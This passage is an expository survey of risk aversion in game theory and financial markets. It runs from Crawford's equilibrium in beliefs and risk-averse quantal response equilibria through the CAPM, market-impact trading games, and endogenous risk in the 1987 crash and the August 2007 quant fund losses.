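In a Nash equilibrium, Row's probabilities describe both what Row does and what Column expects Row to do. In Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs, they describe only what Column expects. Each player gives positive probability only to actions that are best replies for the opponent, and knows what the opponent believes. Row may choose one action for certain, as long as Column does not know which.

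Take γ = 1, and let q be the probability that Row gives to Column playing left. Up wins 2 with probability q, so it has a mean of 2q, a variance of 4q(1 − q) and a score of 2q². Down scores (1 − q) − ½q(1 − q). If Row preferred one of them, Column would know Row's action and would have a single best reply, and the players would be back in the cycle of replies. Row must therefore be indifferent, which requires

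3q² + 3q − 2 = 0, or q = 0.46.

Let p be the probability that Column gives to up. Left then scores −2p − 2p(1 − p) for Column, and right scores −(1 − p) − ½p(1 − p). They are equal when

3p² − 9p + 2 = 0, or p = 0.24.

If the players cared only about expected value, Row would play up and Column would play left, each with probability 1/3. A risk-averse Row dislikes the uncertainty of the prize of 2, so Column must play left more often to keep Row indifferent. A risk-averse Column fears having to pay 2, so Row must play up less often to keep Column indifferent.

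With these beliefs, the game is worth 0.42 ducats to Row, and Column would pay up to 0.85 ducats to avoid playing. Both would gain if Column paid Row 0.60 ducats not to play. The money payoffs still sum to zero, but the players' scores no longer do.

Crawford proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in beliefs if the players' preferences are continuous. Brautbar and colleagues give a short version of the proof for mean-variance players. They score each mixture as the weighted average of the scores of its actions, leaving out the penalty for the variance added by the player's own randomizing. This score is linear in the player's own probabilities, so by Nash's theorem there is an equilibrium in which every action with positive probability is a best reply. Restoring the penalty can lower the scores of mixtures but not of single actions, so those actions are still best replies.

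The concept does not predict what Row will do. Crawford says the model leaves a player's choice among best replies undetermined. The concept also does not explain why Column remains uncertain. The probabilities make sense if Column meets a stranger from a population in which 24% of people play up, but less sense if the same two people play a hundred rounds, because a Row who always plays up soon becomes predictable.

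Crawford also asked whether beliefs respond to payoffs as they do under expected utility. Suppose an outsider adds a ducat to Row's prize of 2, while Column still pays 2. Column's belief about Row stays at 0.24 because it depends only on Column's payoffs, as it does under expected utility. Row's belief about Column, the probability of left that makes Row indifferent, falls from 1/3 to 1/4 if Row maximizes expected value but rises from 0.46 to 1/2 if Row has mean-variance preferences. The larger prize makes playing up less attractive to the mean-variance Row, just as a mean-variance investor may refuse a free lottery ticket. Crawford's assumption about dominating lotteries excludes such cases.

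### A mediator who draws the actions

In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator supplies the missing randomness by drawing a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and privately telling each player their own action. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player ever wants to do something other than what the mediator told them.

Brautbar and colleagues extended correlated equilibrium to risk-averse players. A player who has heard the mediator's advice is uncertain only about the other players' actions, so following the advice adds no variance from the player's own randomizing. The mediator can therefore turn any equilibrium in beliefs into a correlated equilibrium by drawing each player's action independently with the believed probabilities. This means a correlated equilibrium always exists for mean-variance players.

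A mediator can also correlate the players' actions, which benefits everyone in some games. Brautbar and colleagues use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. With γ = 0.081, the mediator can tell each driver to dare with probability 1/4, independently of the other. Or the mediator can tell both to swerve with probability 3/5, only the first to dare with probability 1/5, and only the second to dare with probability 1/5. A driver told to swerve knows the other will be told to dare with probability 1/4, the same as with independent draws, and has no reason to disobey.

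| | Chance that both dare | Mean payoff | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-value drivers toss their own coins | 11% | 4.67 | 6.00 |
| Mediator draws the actions separately | 6% | 5.06 | 4.56 |
| Mediator draws the actions together | 0% | 5.40 | 3.04 |

Correlated equilibrium requires a mediator whom both players trust, and many rivals have none. It also requires only that each player have no reason to deviate from the advice after receiving it. In the game with prizes of 2 and 1, Row's score after the advice is 0.418, whether the mediator recommends up or down. Before the draw, it is 0.406, because Row does not yet know which advice will come. If Column's behaviour did not change, Row would do slightly better by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator and always play up. Mean-variance plans over several periods have the same inconsistency.

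### Exponential players

Players who use the exponential criterion need neither remedy, because Nash's theorem gives them an equilibrium in every finite game. One finds it by replacing each payoff x with its utility, −exp(−γx), and solving the game as if the players cared only about averages. In the same game with γ = 1, Row is indifferent when

q exp(−2) + (1 − q) = q + (1 − q) exp(−1),

which gives q = 0.42. The corresponding equation for Column gives p = 0.21. These are close to the mean-variance beliefs, and the game is worth 0.45 to Row and costs Column 0.86.

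In return, the players must give up variance as their measure of risk and accept the independence condition, which many people's choices violate.

The analysis is harder in games with many moves, where players take turns and chance also plays a part. *Finding Equilibria* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2025) studies games in which players move a token around a network until it reaches an endpoint that fixes everyone's payoff. In one example, the first player can stop, which gives everyone 0, or pass the token to the second, who has the same choice. If both pass, the third player earns 1 and decides which of the other two gains 1 and which loses 1. If the third player decides by tossing a fair coin, expected-value players are willing to pass. Under the exponential criterion with γ = 1, the toss is worth −0.43 to each of them, so at least one of them stops.

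Brice and colleagues proved that such games have an equilibrium for exponential players if no payoff is negative, and they conjecture that this also holds with negative payoffs. But no algorithm can decide, for every game, whether some equilibrium gives each player a value within a chosen range. This problem is undecidable even for expected-value players, so risk aversion is not the cause.

The question does become decidable for extreme players. As γ grows without limit, the exponential criterion approaches the worst payoff that has any chance of occurring, and as γ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the best. Brice and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete when every player is an extreme pessimist or optimist, and that it has a fast algorithm when all are optimists. Such players ignore how likely each outcome is, so a pessimist would turn down a million ducats if the offer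 came with a one-in-a-billion chance of losing one.

### Mixed strategies as portfolios

In some games, the payoffs are random even when everyone's actions are fixed. Singh, Jouini and Lisser (2015), in *Existence of Nash Equilibrium for Chance-Constrained Games*, suppose that each player wants the highest payoff they can count on with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. They prove that a mixed equilibrium exists if the payoffs follow elliptical distributions, including the normal.

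These players behave so differently from mean-variance players because the model evaluates a mixed strategy by averaging the random payoffs, using the strategies' probabilities as weights, just as Markowitz averaged returns using portfolio shares. Suppose the profits of the farm and the mill are normally distributed. In the chance-constrained model, choosing each with probability one half is the same as owning half of each, and the player can count on 5.67 with 95% confidence. Someone who tosses a coin and takes one whole business can count on only 3.43.

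The formula is right for a player who can divide an action into parts. It also works if nature draws the payoffs once and the players then play many rounds, since each player's average payoff approaches the weighted average. *Complementarity formulation of games with random payoffs* (Riccardi, Oggioni and colleagues, 2023) applies games of this kind to an electricity market where companies run conventional and renewable plants. The portfolio interpretation is reasonable there because a company can divide its production between plants.

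For a single round against an unpredictable opponent, the formula omits the most important risk. The prizes of 2 and 1 are fixed sums, so the weighted average has no variance however the players randomise. The players therefore act as if they cared only about expected value, and the equilibrium is again 1/3 and 1/3.

### Drivers who dislike uncertain delays

Yekkehkhany and Nagi (2020), in *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Autonomous Vehicles in Stochastic Congestion Games*, study drivers choosing routes through a network where the delay on each road is random and depends on how many drivers use it. They state that every finite game of this kind has a mean-variance equilibrium. This seems to contradict the results of Crawford and of Brautbar and colleagues.

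The two results are consistent because they define a best response differently. Yekkehkhany and Nagi first find the routes that minimise the variance of the delay plus ρ times its mean, which corresponds to γ = 2/ρ. They then count every probability distribution over those routes as a best response. A driver who tosses a coin between two equally good routes therefore incurs no penalty for the toss, even if the routes have different average delays. By this definition, the game with prizes of 2 and 1 also has an equilibrium, at 0.46 and 0.24. The theorem establishes an equilibrium in beliefs, which can exist even when players who count the variance of their own tosses have no Nash equilibrium.

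For many road networks, the distinction makes no difference. If the delays on different roads are independent, the variance of a route is the sum of the variances of its roads. If all drivers also have the same γ, each road has a cost, its mean delay plus γ/2 times its variance, that depends only on the number of drivers using it. In 1973, the economist Robert Rosenthal showed that games with such costs have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. He added up each road's cost with one driver, with two, and so on up to its actual number of drivers, and then totalled these sums over all roads. When a driver switches to a better route, the total falls by exactly what that driver saves. There are finitely many ways to assign drivers to routes, so the switching must stop. The result is an equilibrium even for drivers who dislike the risk added by their own randomising. The argument does not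 cover correlated delays, which Yekkehkhany and Nagi also allow.

Risk aversion can also reduce congestion. In one of their examples, drivers choose between a slow road that takes about an hour and a fast one whose average delay, in hours, equals the share s of drivers who use it. The fast road's delay is near s/4 with probability 0.4 and near 3s/2 otherwise. Drivers who minimize expected delay all take the fast road and average an hour. With γ = 2, about 77% take it, and the average delay across both roads falls to 0.83 hours. The lowest possible average is 0.75 hours, with half the drivers on each road. Risk aversion helps here because the road that becomes overcrowded is also the less predictable one.

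Yekkehkhany, Murray and Nagi (2020), in *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games*, propose another criterion, in which each player chooses the action most likely to give the highest payoff in a single round. An equilibrium exists in every finite game, again because mixtures of best actions count as best responses. But this is probably not risk aversion. A player using this criterion would sell the one-ducat ticket that has one chance in a hundred of paying 100, because selling beats doing nothing 99 times out of 100.

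### Cautious players who make mistakes

A Nash equilibrium can exist and still be very hard to compute, even in two-player games. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) makes equilibrium easier to compute by assuming that players are risk-averse and make mistakes.

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal responses to game theory in 1995 to model players' mistakes. A player chooses better actions more often than worse ones but does not always choose the best. This alone does not make players cautious. As *Downside Risk-Aware Equilibria for Strategic Decision-Making* (2025) points out, players in a quantal response equilibrium still judge actions by their expected reward, which may conceal a rare, very large loss.

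Mazumdar and colleagues model risk aversion with convex risk measures, which include the exponential criterion but not the mean-variance score, which is not monotone. Each player imagines an adversary who can change the opponent's strategy but incurs a penalty for doing so, like nature in Hansen and Sargent's model. A second adjustment to the player's score accounts for mistakes. One version adds ε times the sum of the logarithms of the player's own probabilities, which keeps every probability above zero. A larger ε means more mistakes. A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) is a set of strategies from which no player can raise this adjusted score by deviating alone. An RQE exists in every finite game because players do not count their own randomising as a risk.

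The model has two forms. The first evaluates the risk of each action separately and then averages the results. With this form, exponential players who make no mistakes have the same equilibrium as under expected utility. The second averages payoffs over the player's own actions before evaluating risk, so it treats a mixed strategy as a portfolio. If Row plays up a third of the time, this form treats Row as receiving 2/3 of a ducat for certain, whatever Column does. Without mistakes, both equilibrium probabilities are 1/3 for every γ.

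The main computational result concerns the form that averages first. Mazumdar and colleagues turn the two-player game into a four-player one by making each imagined adversary a player. All four then use no-regret learning, a family of methods that adjust a strategy after each round until its average result is nearly as good as that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If players are cautious enough and make enough mistakes, the averages of the two original players' strategies approach an RQE, whatever the payoffs. For the exponential criterion and the logarithmic adjustment, the condition is

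γ₁γ₂ε₁ε₂ ≥ 1,

where the subscripts refer to the two players.

This condition is demanding. The next table gives the equilibrium of the game with prizes of 2 and 1 under each set of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Chance of left | Chance of up |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mean-variance, γ = 1, equilibrium in beliefs | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Exponential, γ = 1, each action evaluated separately | 0.42 | 0.21 |
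| Exponential, any γ, own actions averaged first | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The same with mistakes, γ = 1 and ε = 1 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| The same with mistakes, γ = 10 and ε = 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

If γ is 1 for both players, ε must be at least 1, and Row then chooses almost at random. A smaller ε requires more risk-averse players, meaning a larger γ. With γ = 10, a player would sell a 50% chance of winning one ducat for 0.07 ducats. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning may also work when the condition isn't met.

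Mazumdar and colleagues argue that realistic behaviour satisfies the condition. They took 13 two-player games that other researchers had tested in laboratories, including one from a 2003 study of risk aversion by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey. For every game, they found parameters within the permitted range that reproduced people's average strategies to within 1%. However, they fitted four parameters to only two averages in each game. The results therefore show that the permitted range includes human-like play, but they do not test whether the model can predict it.

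They extended the method to games with several steps by solving for an RQE at the last step and working backwards. They then simulated two agents crossing a grid of 36 squares, some of which were cliffs. An agent received 1 for reaching its goal and −2 for falling. Its moves went in the intended direction 90% of the time, but only 50% when the other agent was close. With one set of parameters, the first agent took a long route away from the cliff, and the second avoided the first so carefully that it never reached its goal. With another set, both reached their goals by riskier routes, and the first waited in a corner for the second to pass.

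Other researchers soon extended these results. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) and *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) give learning methods that converge to an RQE in games with many steps. *Robust Mean-Field Games with Risk Aversion and Bounded Rationality* (2026) adapts RQE to games with very large populations, where the players' risk comes from not knowing the population's initial distribution.

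*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) applies RQE to agents that must work together. With quadratic payoffs, each player's best response is a normal distribution centred on some action. If the player is too cautious for the amount of noise in the others' behaviour, every strategy has infinite risk and no best response exists. Jacobson's controller has a similar limit.

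A player may judge a plan differently after learning private information. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (2026) allows players to revise their risk preferences when this happens. In an example with expected shortfall, a pair of strategies remains an equilibrium after the players learn their private information only if they also revise their risk preferences.

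## Investors whose choices affect one another

Markowitz gave advice to a single investor. In the early 1960s William Sharpe asked what would happen to the prices of securities if every investor took that advice. His answer, the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), appeared in 1964, and John Lintner and Jan Mossin soon arrived at much the same theory. In his Nobel lecture, *Capital Asset Prices with and without Negative Holdings*, Sharpe (1990) classed Markowitz's theory as prescriptive and the CAPM as descriptive, because the CAPM explains how a competitive market sets prices.

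### If everyone follows the rule

The model assumes that investors agree on expected returns and covariances, trade without costs, and can borrow or lend at the risk-free rate r. They may differ in γ. At investor k's best portfolio, as in the critical line algorithm, a little more of any security changes the score at the same rate. For the risk-free asset this rate is r, so for any security i

μᵢ − γₖ × Cov(Rᵢ, Rₖ) = r,

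where Rᵢ is the return on the security and Rₖ the return on the investor's whole portfolio. Rearranging gives Cov(Rᵢ, Rₖ) = (μᵢ − r)/γₖ.

The next step is to average this equation over all investors, weighting each by wealth. Every share belongs to somebody, and one investor's borrowing is another's lending, so the average of all the portfolios is the market portfolio, which holds every security in proportion to its total value. Writing M for the market, and 1/Γ for the wealth-weighted average of 1/γₖ,

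Cov(Rᵢ, R_M) = (μᵢ − r)/Γ.

The same equation holds for the market itself, so V_M = (E_M − r)/Γ. Dividing one by the other removes Γ:

μᵢ − r = βᵢ × (E_M − r), where βᵢ = Cov(Rᵢ, R_M)/V_M.

In the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), a security's expected return above the risk-free rate depends on its beta (β), not its total variance. Beta measures how strongly the security's return moves with the market's.

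The formula holds for assets A and B, which return 8% and 12% on average, if they are the only securities and the risk-free rate is 4%. Suppose investors with γ = 12 hold half the wealth and investors with γ = 4 hold the other half. As in Tobin's model, both groups hold two parts of A to one of B, and the first group wants to lend exactly what the second wants to borrow. The market returns 9.3% on average, which is 5.3 points above the risk-free rate, and the betas are 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B. Multiplying the betas by 5.3 points gives 4 points for A and 8 for B, which match their average returns above the risk-free rate.

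Investors can also use the model to price new securities. If they expect a small company to be worth 110 ducats in a year and its beta is 1.5, it must return 12%, so its price today is 98.2 ducats. If its returns are independent of the market's, its beta is zero and its price is 105.8 ducats, however uncertain the 110 may be, because investors can diversify away nearly all of that risk. The model has been less successful at describing real markets. In 1992 Eugene Fama and Kenneth French found almost no relation between beta and average return among American shares from 1963 to 1990.

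Investors in Sharpe's model affect one another because their combined choices determine prices. They do not act strategically, because each is too small to move a price and does not need to predict what the others will do. Markowitz's assumption that returns do not depend on what the investor buys therefore holds for each investor individually, but not for all of them together.

### Selling the same shares

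A fund that sells a large block of shares lowers the price for itself and for any rival selling the same shares. In *Nash equilibrium for risk-averse investors in a market impact game*, Luo and Schied (2019) study any number of traders who must each close a position in the same stock by the end of the day. Each sale pushes the price down, and the price then gradually recovers. Orders placed at the same time are executed in random order. The traders know one another's plans and dislike both the expected cost of selling and its variance.

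A simplified version has two traders, two dates and one block of shares each. Selling a block lowers the price by a dollar at once, and a fraction a of that fall remains at the second date. The price also moves randomly between the dates, so shares that a trader keeps until later are risky. Let g be γ times the variance of that movement. If the rival sells a share y of their block at the first date, the trader's score is highest when the share x that they sell at the first date satisfies

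(2 − 2a + g)x = 1.5 − a + g − (1 − a)y.

The best reply x is therefore a straight line in y. In the game with prizes of 2 and 1, Row's best reply jumped from one action to the other, and without a willingness to randomise the two players' replies never met. Here each trader picks a quantity, the cost curves upwards as that quantity moves away from its best value, and a small change in the rival's plan causes a small change in the reply. The two lines cross exactly once, at

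x = (1.5 − a + g)/(3 − 3a + g).

| Part of the price fall that lasts (a) | Risk penalty (g) | Sold first by a trader alone | Sold first by each of two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 67% | 75% |
| 80% | 0 | 50% | 117% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 78% | 109% |

In every row, a trader sells sooner with a rival than alone. Risk aversion also speeds up the first sale, except when there are two rivals and price falls are long-lasting. In that case, each rival sells more than they own at the first date and buys the excess back at the second. Risk aversion reduces that excess, because shares sold short are as risky to carry over as shares not yet sold. With a = 80% and no risk penalty, this overselling costs each trader $1.08 a share on average, against $0.90 if both sold half at each date, but neither can safely slow down alone.

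A rival can profit without owning any shares. With a = 50% and no risk penalty, the rival sells short shares equal to a third of the owner's block at the first date and buys them back at the second, after the owner's sales have lowered the price. The rival gains about 6 cents for each share in the block, and the owner's cost rises from 38 cents a share to 44. Traders call this predatory trading. Earlier research explained the alternation of buying and selling as a defence against it. Luo and Schied see a resemblance between this alternation and the flash crash of May 2010, when high-frequency traders rapidly passed the same contracts back and forth.

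Their main theorem covers any number of traders and dates. If mean-variance traders commit to fixed plans at the start, which avoids the time inconsistency of their criterion, there is exactly one equilibrium. The same plans are an equilibrium for traders who use the exponential criterion, provided that price changes would be normally distributed if nobody in the game traded. Each trader's cost under fixed plans is then also normally distributed, and the two criteria coincide for normal distributions. Exponential traders may change their plans during the day, but they have no reason to when their rivals' plans are fixed. It is unknown whether they have other equilibria.

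Simulations in the same paper show that a high enough transaction cost stops traders from buying back. When all the traders start with the same position, the level needed depends on the number of traders but apparently not on γ, which Luo and Schied found "highly surprising". In the two-date version, γ does not matter because at exactly that level everyone sells the whole block at the first date, so nobody carries any risk to the second.

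Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on limiting the number of trades. Earlier work on two risk-neutral traders who can trade continuously found an equilibrium only in special cases.

### Keeping up with other investors

Fund managers attract clients by doing better than their rivals, so they may care about relative as well as absolute wealth. Suppose each investor wants a high mean and a low variance for their own wealth minus θ times the average wealth of the others, where θ is between 0 and 1. All of them can buy one stock, whose return above the interest rate has mean m and variance s². An investor who holds π while the others hold p on average has a score, apart from a constant, of

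m(π − θp) − (γ/2)s²(π − θp)².

Only the difference π − θp matters, and its best value is m/(γs²), which is what the investor would hold if they ignored everyone else. Call this the solo holding, H. Then π = H + θp. If all the investors are alike, π equals p, and so

π = H/(1 − θ).

In the ten-year example, the investor who followed the subgame-perfect plan kept 50 in the stock, so H is 50.

| θ | Holding of each investor |
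|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 500 |
| 1 | No equilibrium |

With θ = 0.5, an investor whose rivals hold 50 wants to hold 75. The rivals then want 87.5, and as investors keep adjusting, their holdings approach 100. At θ = 1, each investor wants to hold 50 more than the others' average, which they cannot all do at once. An equilibrium exists again if even one investor has θ below 1. For example, if one of two investors has θ = 1 and the other has θ = 0.5, the first holds 200 and the second holds 150.

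Competing does not improve the measure the investors care about, π − θp, which is still 50. But with θ = 0.5, it doubles their absolute risk. Over the ten years, the chance that an investor who starts with 100 loses at least that much rises from about 0.002% to 0.6%.

These investors take prices as given. If all investors behaved this way, the extra demand would raise prices and lower expected returns. Repeating the CAPM derivation with relative wealth gives E_M − r = Γ(1 − θ)V_M. In the example with A and B, θ = 0.5 would halve the market risk premium from 5.3 percentage points to 2.7.

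*Partial Information in a Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection Game* (Huang and Sun, 2025) solves the one-stock game for investors who trade continuously and differ in γ. Each investor's strategy must be a best response to the others' strategies and to the investor's own later choices. If θ is the same for all, each investor holds the amount they would choose alone plus θ/(1 − θ) times the group's average solo amount. For example, when θ = 0.5, a cautious manager who would hold 20 alone holds 70 in a group whose solo holdings average 50.

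Investors in Huang and Sun's model buy more because holding less than their rivals has become a risk. Huang and Sun instead attribute the larger holdings to the wish to beat the average. But their formula allows θ to differ between the mean and the variance, and when θ is zero in the variance, the holdings no longer depend on the other investors.

Huang and Sun also simulate ten investors who do not know whether the stock's expected return is 20% or 2% and must infer it from the price. Putting a weight of 0.2 on relative wealth raised by about 25% the chance that every fund fell below a warning level, but made no difference when investors knew the expected return. They describe the increase as "downward self-reinforcement". But no investor's holding in their model responds to anyone's wealth, so losses do not reinforce themselves. Instead, a weight of 0.2 enlarges the average position by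 a quarter, and the losses grow with it.

*Competitive optimal portfolio selection under mean-variance criterion* (Shao, Xu and Zhang, 2025) studies investors who commit to their plans at the start. Each has their own stock, but the same random shocks drive all the stocks. The number of equilibria depends partly on whether all the stocks have the same Sharpe ratio at every moment, and whether the interest rate and Sharpe ratios follow paths known in advance. If at least one investor has θ below 1, either condition guarantees exactly one equilibrium. If neither holds, there may be one, none or infinitely many, although a short enough horizon guarantees exactly one. If every θ is 1, there are none or infinitely many when only one condition holds, and none when both hold, as in the simple calculation.

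Possamaï and Rossato study a more general game in which each player must anticipate their own later selves and can influence the drift of everyone else's wealth. They show that the subgame-perfect equilibria correspond to the solutions of a system of equations, three for each player, but this does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Because the system grows with the number of players, they also study a limit in which each player responds to the whole population instead of to particular rivals. If the players are alike and the limiting game has only one equilibrium, the equilibria of the finite games approach it at a rate that can be calculated.

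*A non-zero-sum game with reinforcement learning under mean-variance framework* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2025) models two investors who learn an equilibrium without knowing the market's parameters. The investors draw their positions at random to explore, which a mean-variance investor would not normally do, so the objective includes a bonus for randomness. Since each investor's problem depends only on the gap between the two positions, the game separates into two individual problems.

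### Risk that investors create together

In all these models, the random part of the price comes from outside the market. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) argue that the most damaging shocks in financial markets are those the market itself produces and amplifies. They compare such a market to London's Millennium footbridge, which swayed violently when it opened in June 2000. A walker pushes slightly sideways with each step, and the pushes of thousands of independent walkers would nearly cancel. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which moved it further. In later tests, the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then grew sharply when ten more joined them.

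A bank's risk model usually treats price movements like the results of a roulette wheel, which do not depend on anybody's bets. Danielsson and Shin think poker is a better comparison. If many banks hold the same shares and have the same limit on value at risk, a fall in price raises the risk they all measure, so they all sell and the price falls further.

The effect depends on how far the banks' sales move the price. For example, suppose the banks estimate each day's variance as 94% of the previous estimate plus 6% of the latest squared return, a common formula, and hold a number of shares inversely proportional to the resulting standard deviation. The standard deviation starts at 1% a day. Then bad news lowers the price by 3%, and no further news follows.

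| Price fall when banks sell a tenth of their original shares | Total price fall | Highest measured standard deviation | Shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 18% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 20% |
| 2% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 37% |
| 3% | 20.4% | 2.8% | 64% |

Like the bridge, this market becomes unstable past a certain point. In the last row, the share looks very risky in the banks' records, but most of that risk comes from their own selling. Each bank is following a sensible rule, and a bank that refused to sell would break its limit and hold a falling asset.

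Forced selling also creates correlation, which weakens diversification when investors need it. If 100 shares have independent news and each has a daily standard deviation of 1%, an equal holding of all of them has a standard deviation of 0.1%. If the same investors own all 100, and their trading adds a common price movement that also has a standard deviation of 1%, the correlation between any two shares rises from 0 to 0.5 and the portfolio's standard deviation rises to about 1%.

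Danielsson and Shin's main historical case is the crash of October 1987. Investors with about $100 billion, some 3% of the market's value, followed portfolio insurance, which meant selling shares as prices fell and buying as they rose. Between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October, the market fell by about 10%. Under the strategy, these investors should have sold about $12 billion of shares, but they had sold only about $4 billion. Much of their selling was therefore still to come on Monday 19 October, when the Dow Jones index lost 22.6%. Economists dispute how much of the crash portfolio insurance explains. Richard Roll pointed out in 1988 that prices had also collapsed in countries where such strategies were rare.

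### August 2007

Funds that choose shares by statistical methods provide a clearer case, because their losses came when little else was happening. Many were market-neutral, buying some shares and selling others short in equal amounts, so their beta was close to zero. They also held hundreds of positions, so they were well protected by the standards of mean-variance theory.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' holdings, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Each day the strategy buys the American shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better.

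| August 2007 | Simulated strategy | S&P 500 index |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The strategy's daily standard deviation in 2006 was 0.52%. Its 6.85% loss over three days was 7.6 times the corresponding three-day standard deviation, and its gain on Friday was 11.4 times the daily one. Over the whole week it lost only 0.43%.

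Real funds did much worse, because they had borrowed to enlarge their positions and many reduced them before Friday. A fund with positions worth four times its capital would lose 27% of that capital from Tuesday to Thursday. If it kept its positions, it would recover nearly all of this on Friday and end 4% down. If it halved them on Thursday night to comply with a risk limit, it would end 16% down. Newspapers reported that a Renaissance Technologies fund had lost 8.7% for the month so far, a Highbridge fund 18%, and a Goldman Sachs fund more than 30% in a single week. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns were normally distributed, even one such day would come less than once in 10¹³⁵ years, so a model that implies those odds omits the cause of the losses.

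Khandani and Lo hypothesize that one or more large portfolios of this kind had to sell quickly, perhaps to meet demands for cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. The sales pushed down the shares that similar funds owned and pushed up those they had sold short. Other funds lost money and cut their positions, which spread the losses. Friday's rebound supports this explanation, since prices that fall because of forced selling should recover when the selling stops, unlike prices that fall on bad news.

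Crowding had made the funds more vulnerable. The simulated strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as more money went into similar trades, and funds borrowed more to maintain their profits. The strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was nearing collapse.

The first study was explicitly tentative. Khandani and Lo (2011) followed it up in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, using records of individual transactions. They traced the selling back to July and found signs of two rapid liquidations, one on 1 August between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. and a longer one on 6 August from the opening of the market until 1 p.m. From 8 August, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares temporarily withdrew their money, leaving fewer buyers for the shares the funds still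 had to sell. Both studies infer the sales from prices and trades, and neither identifies the fund that sold first.
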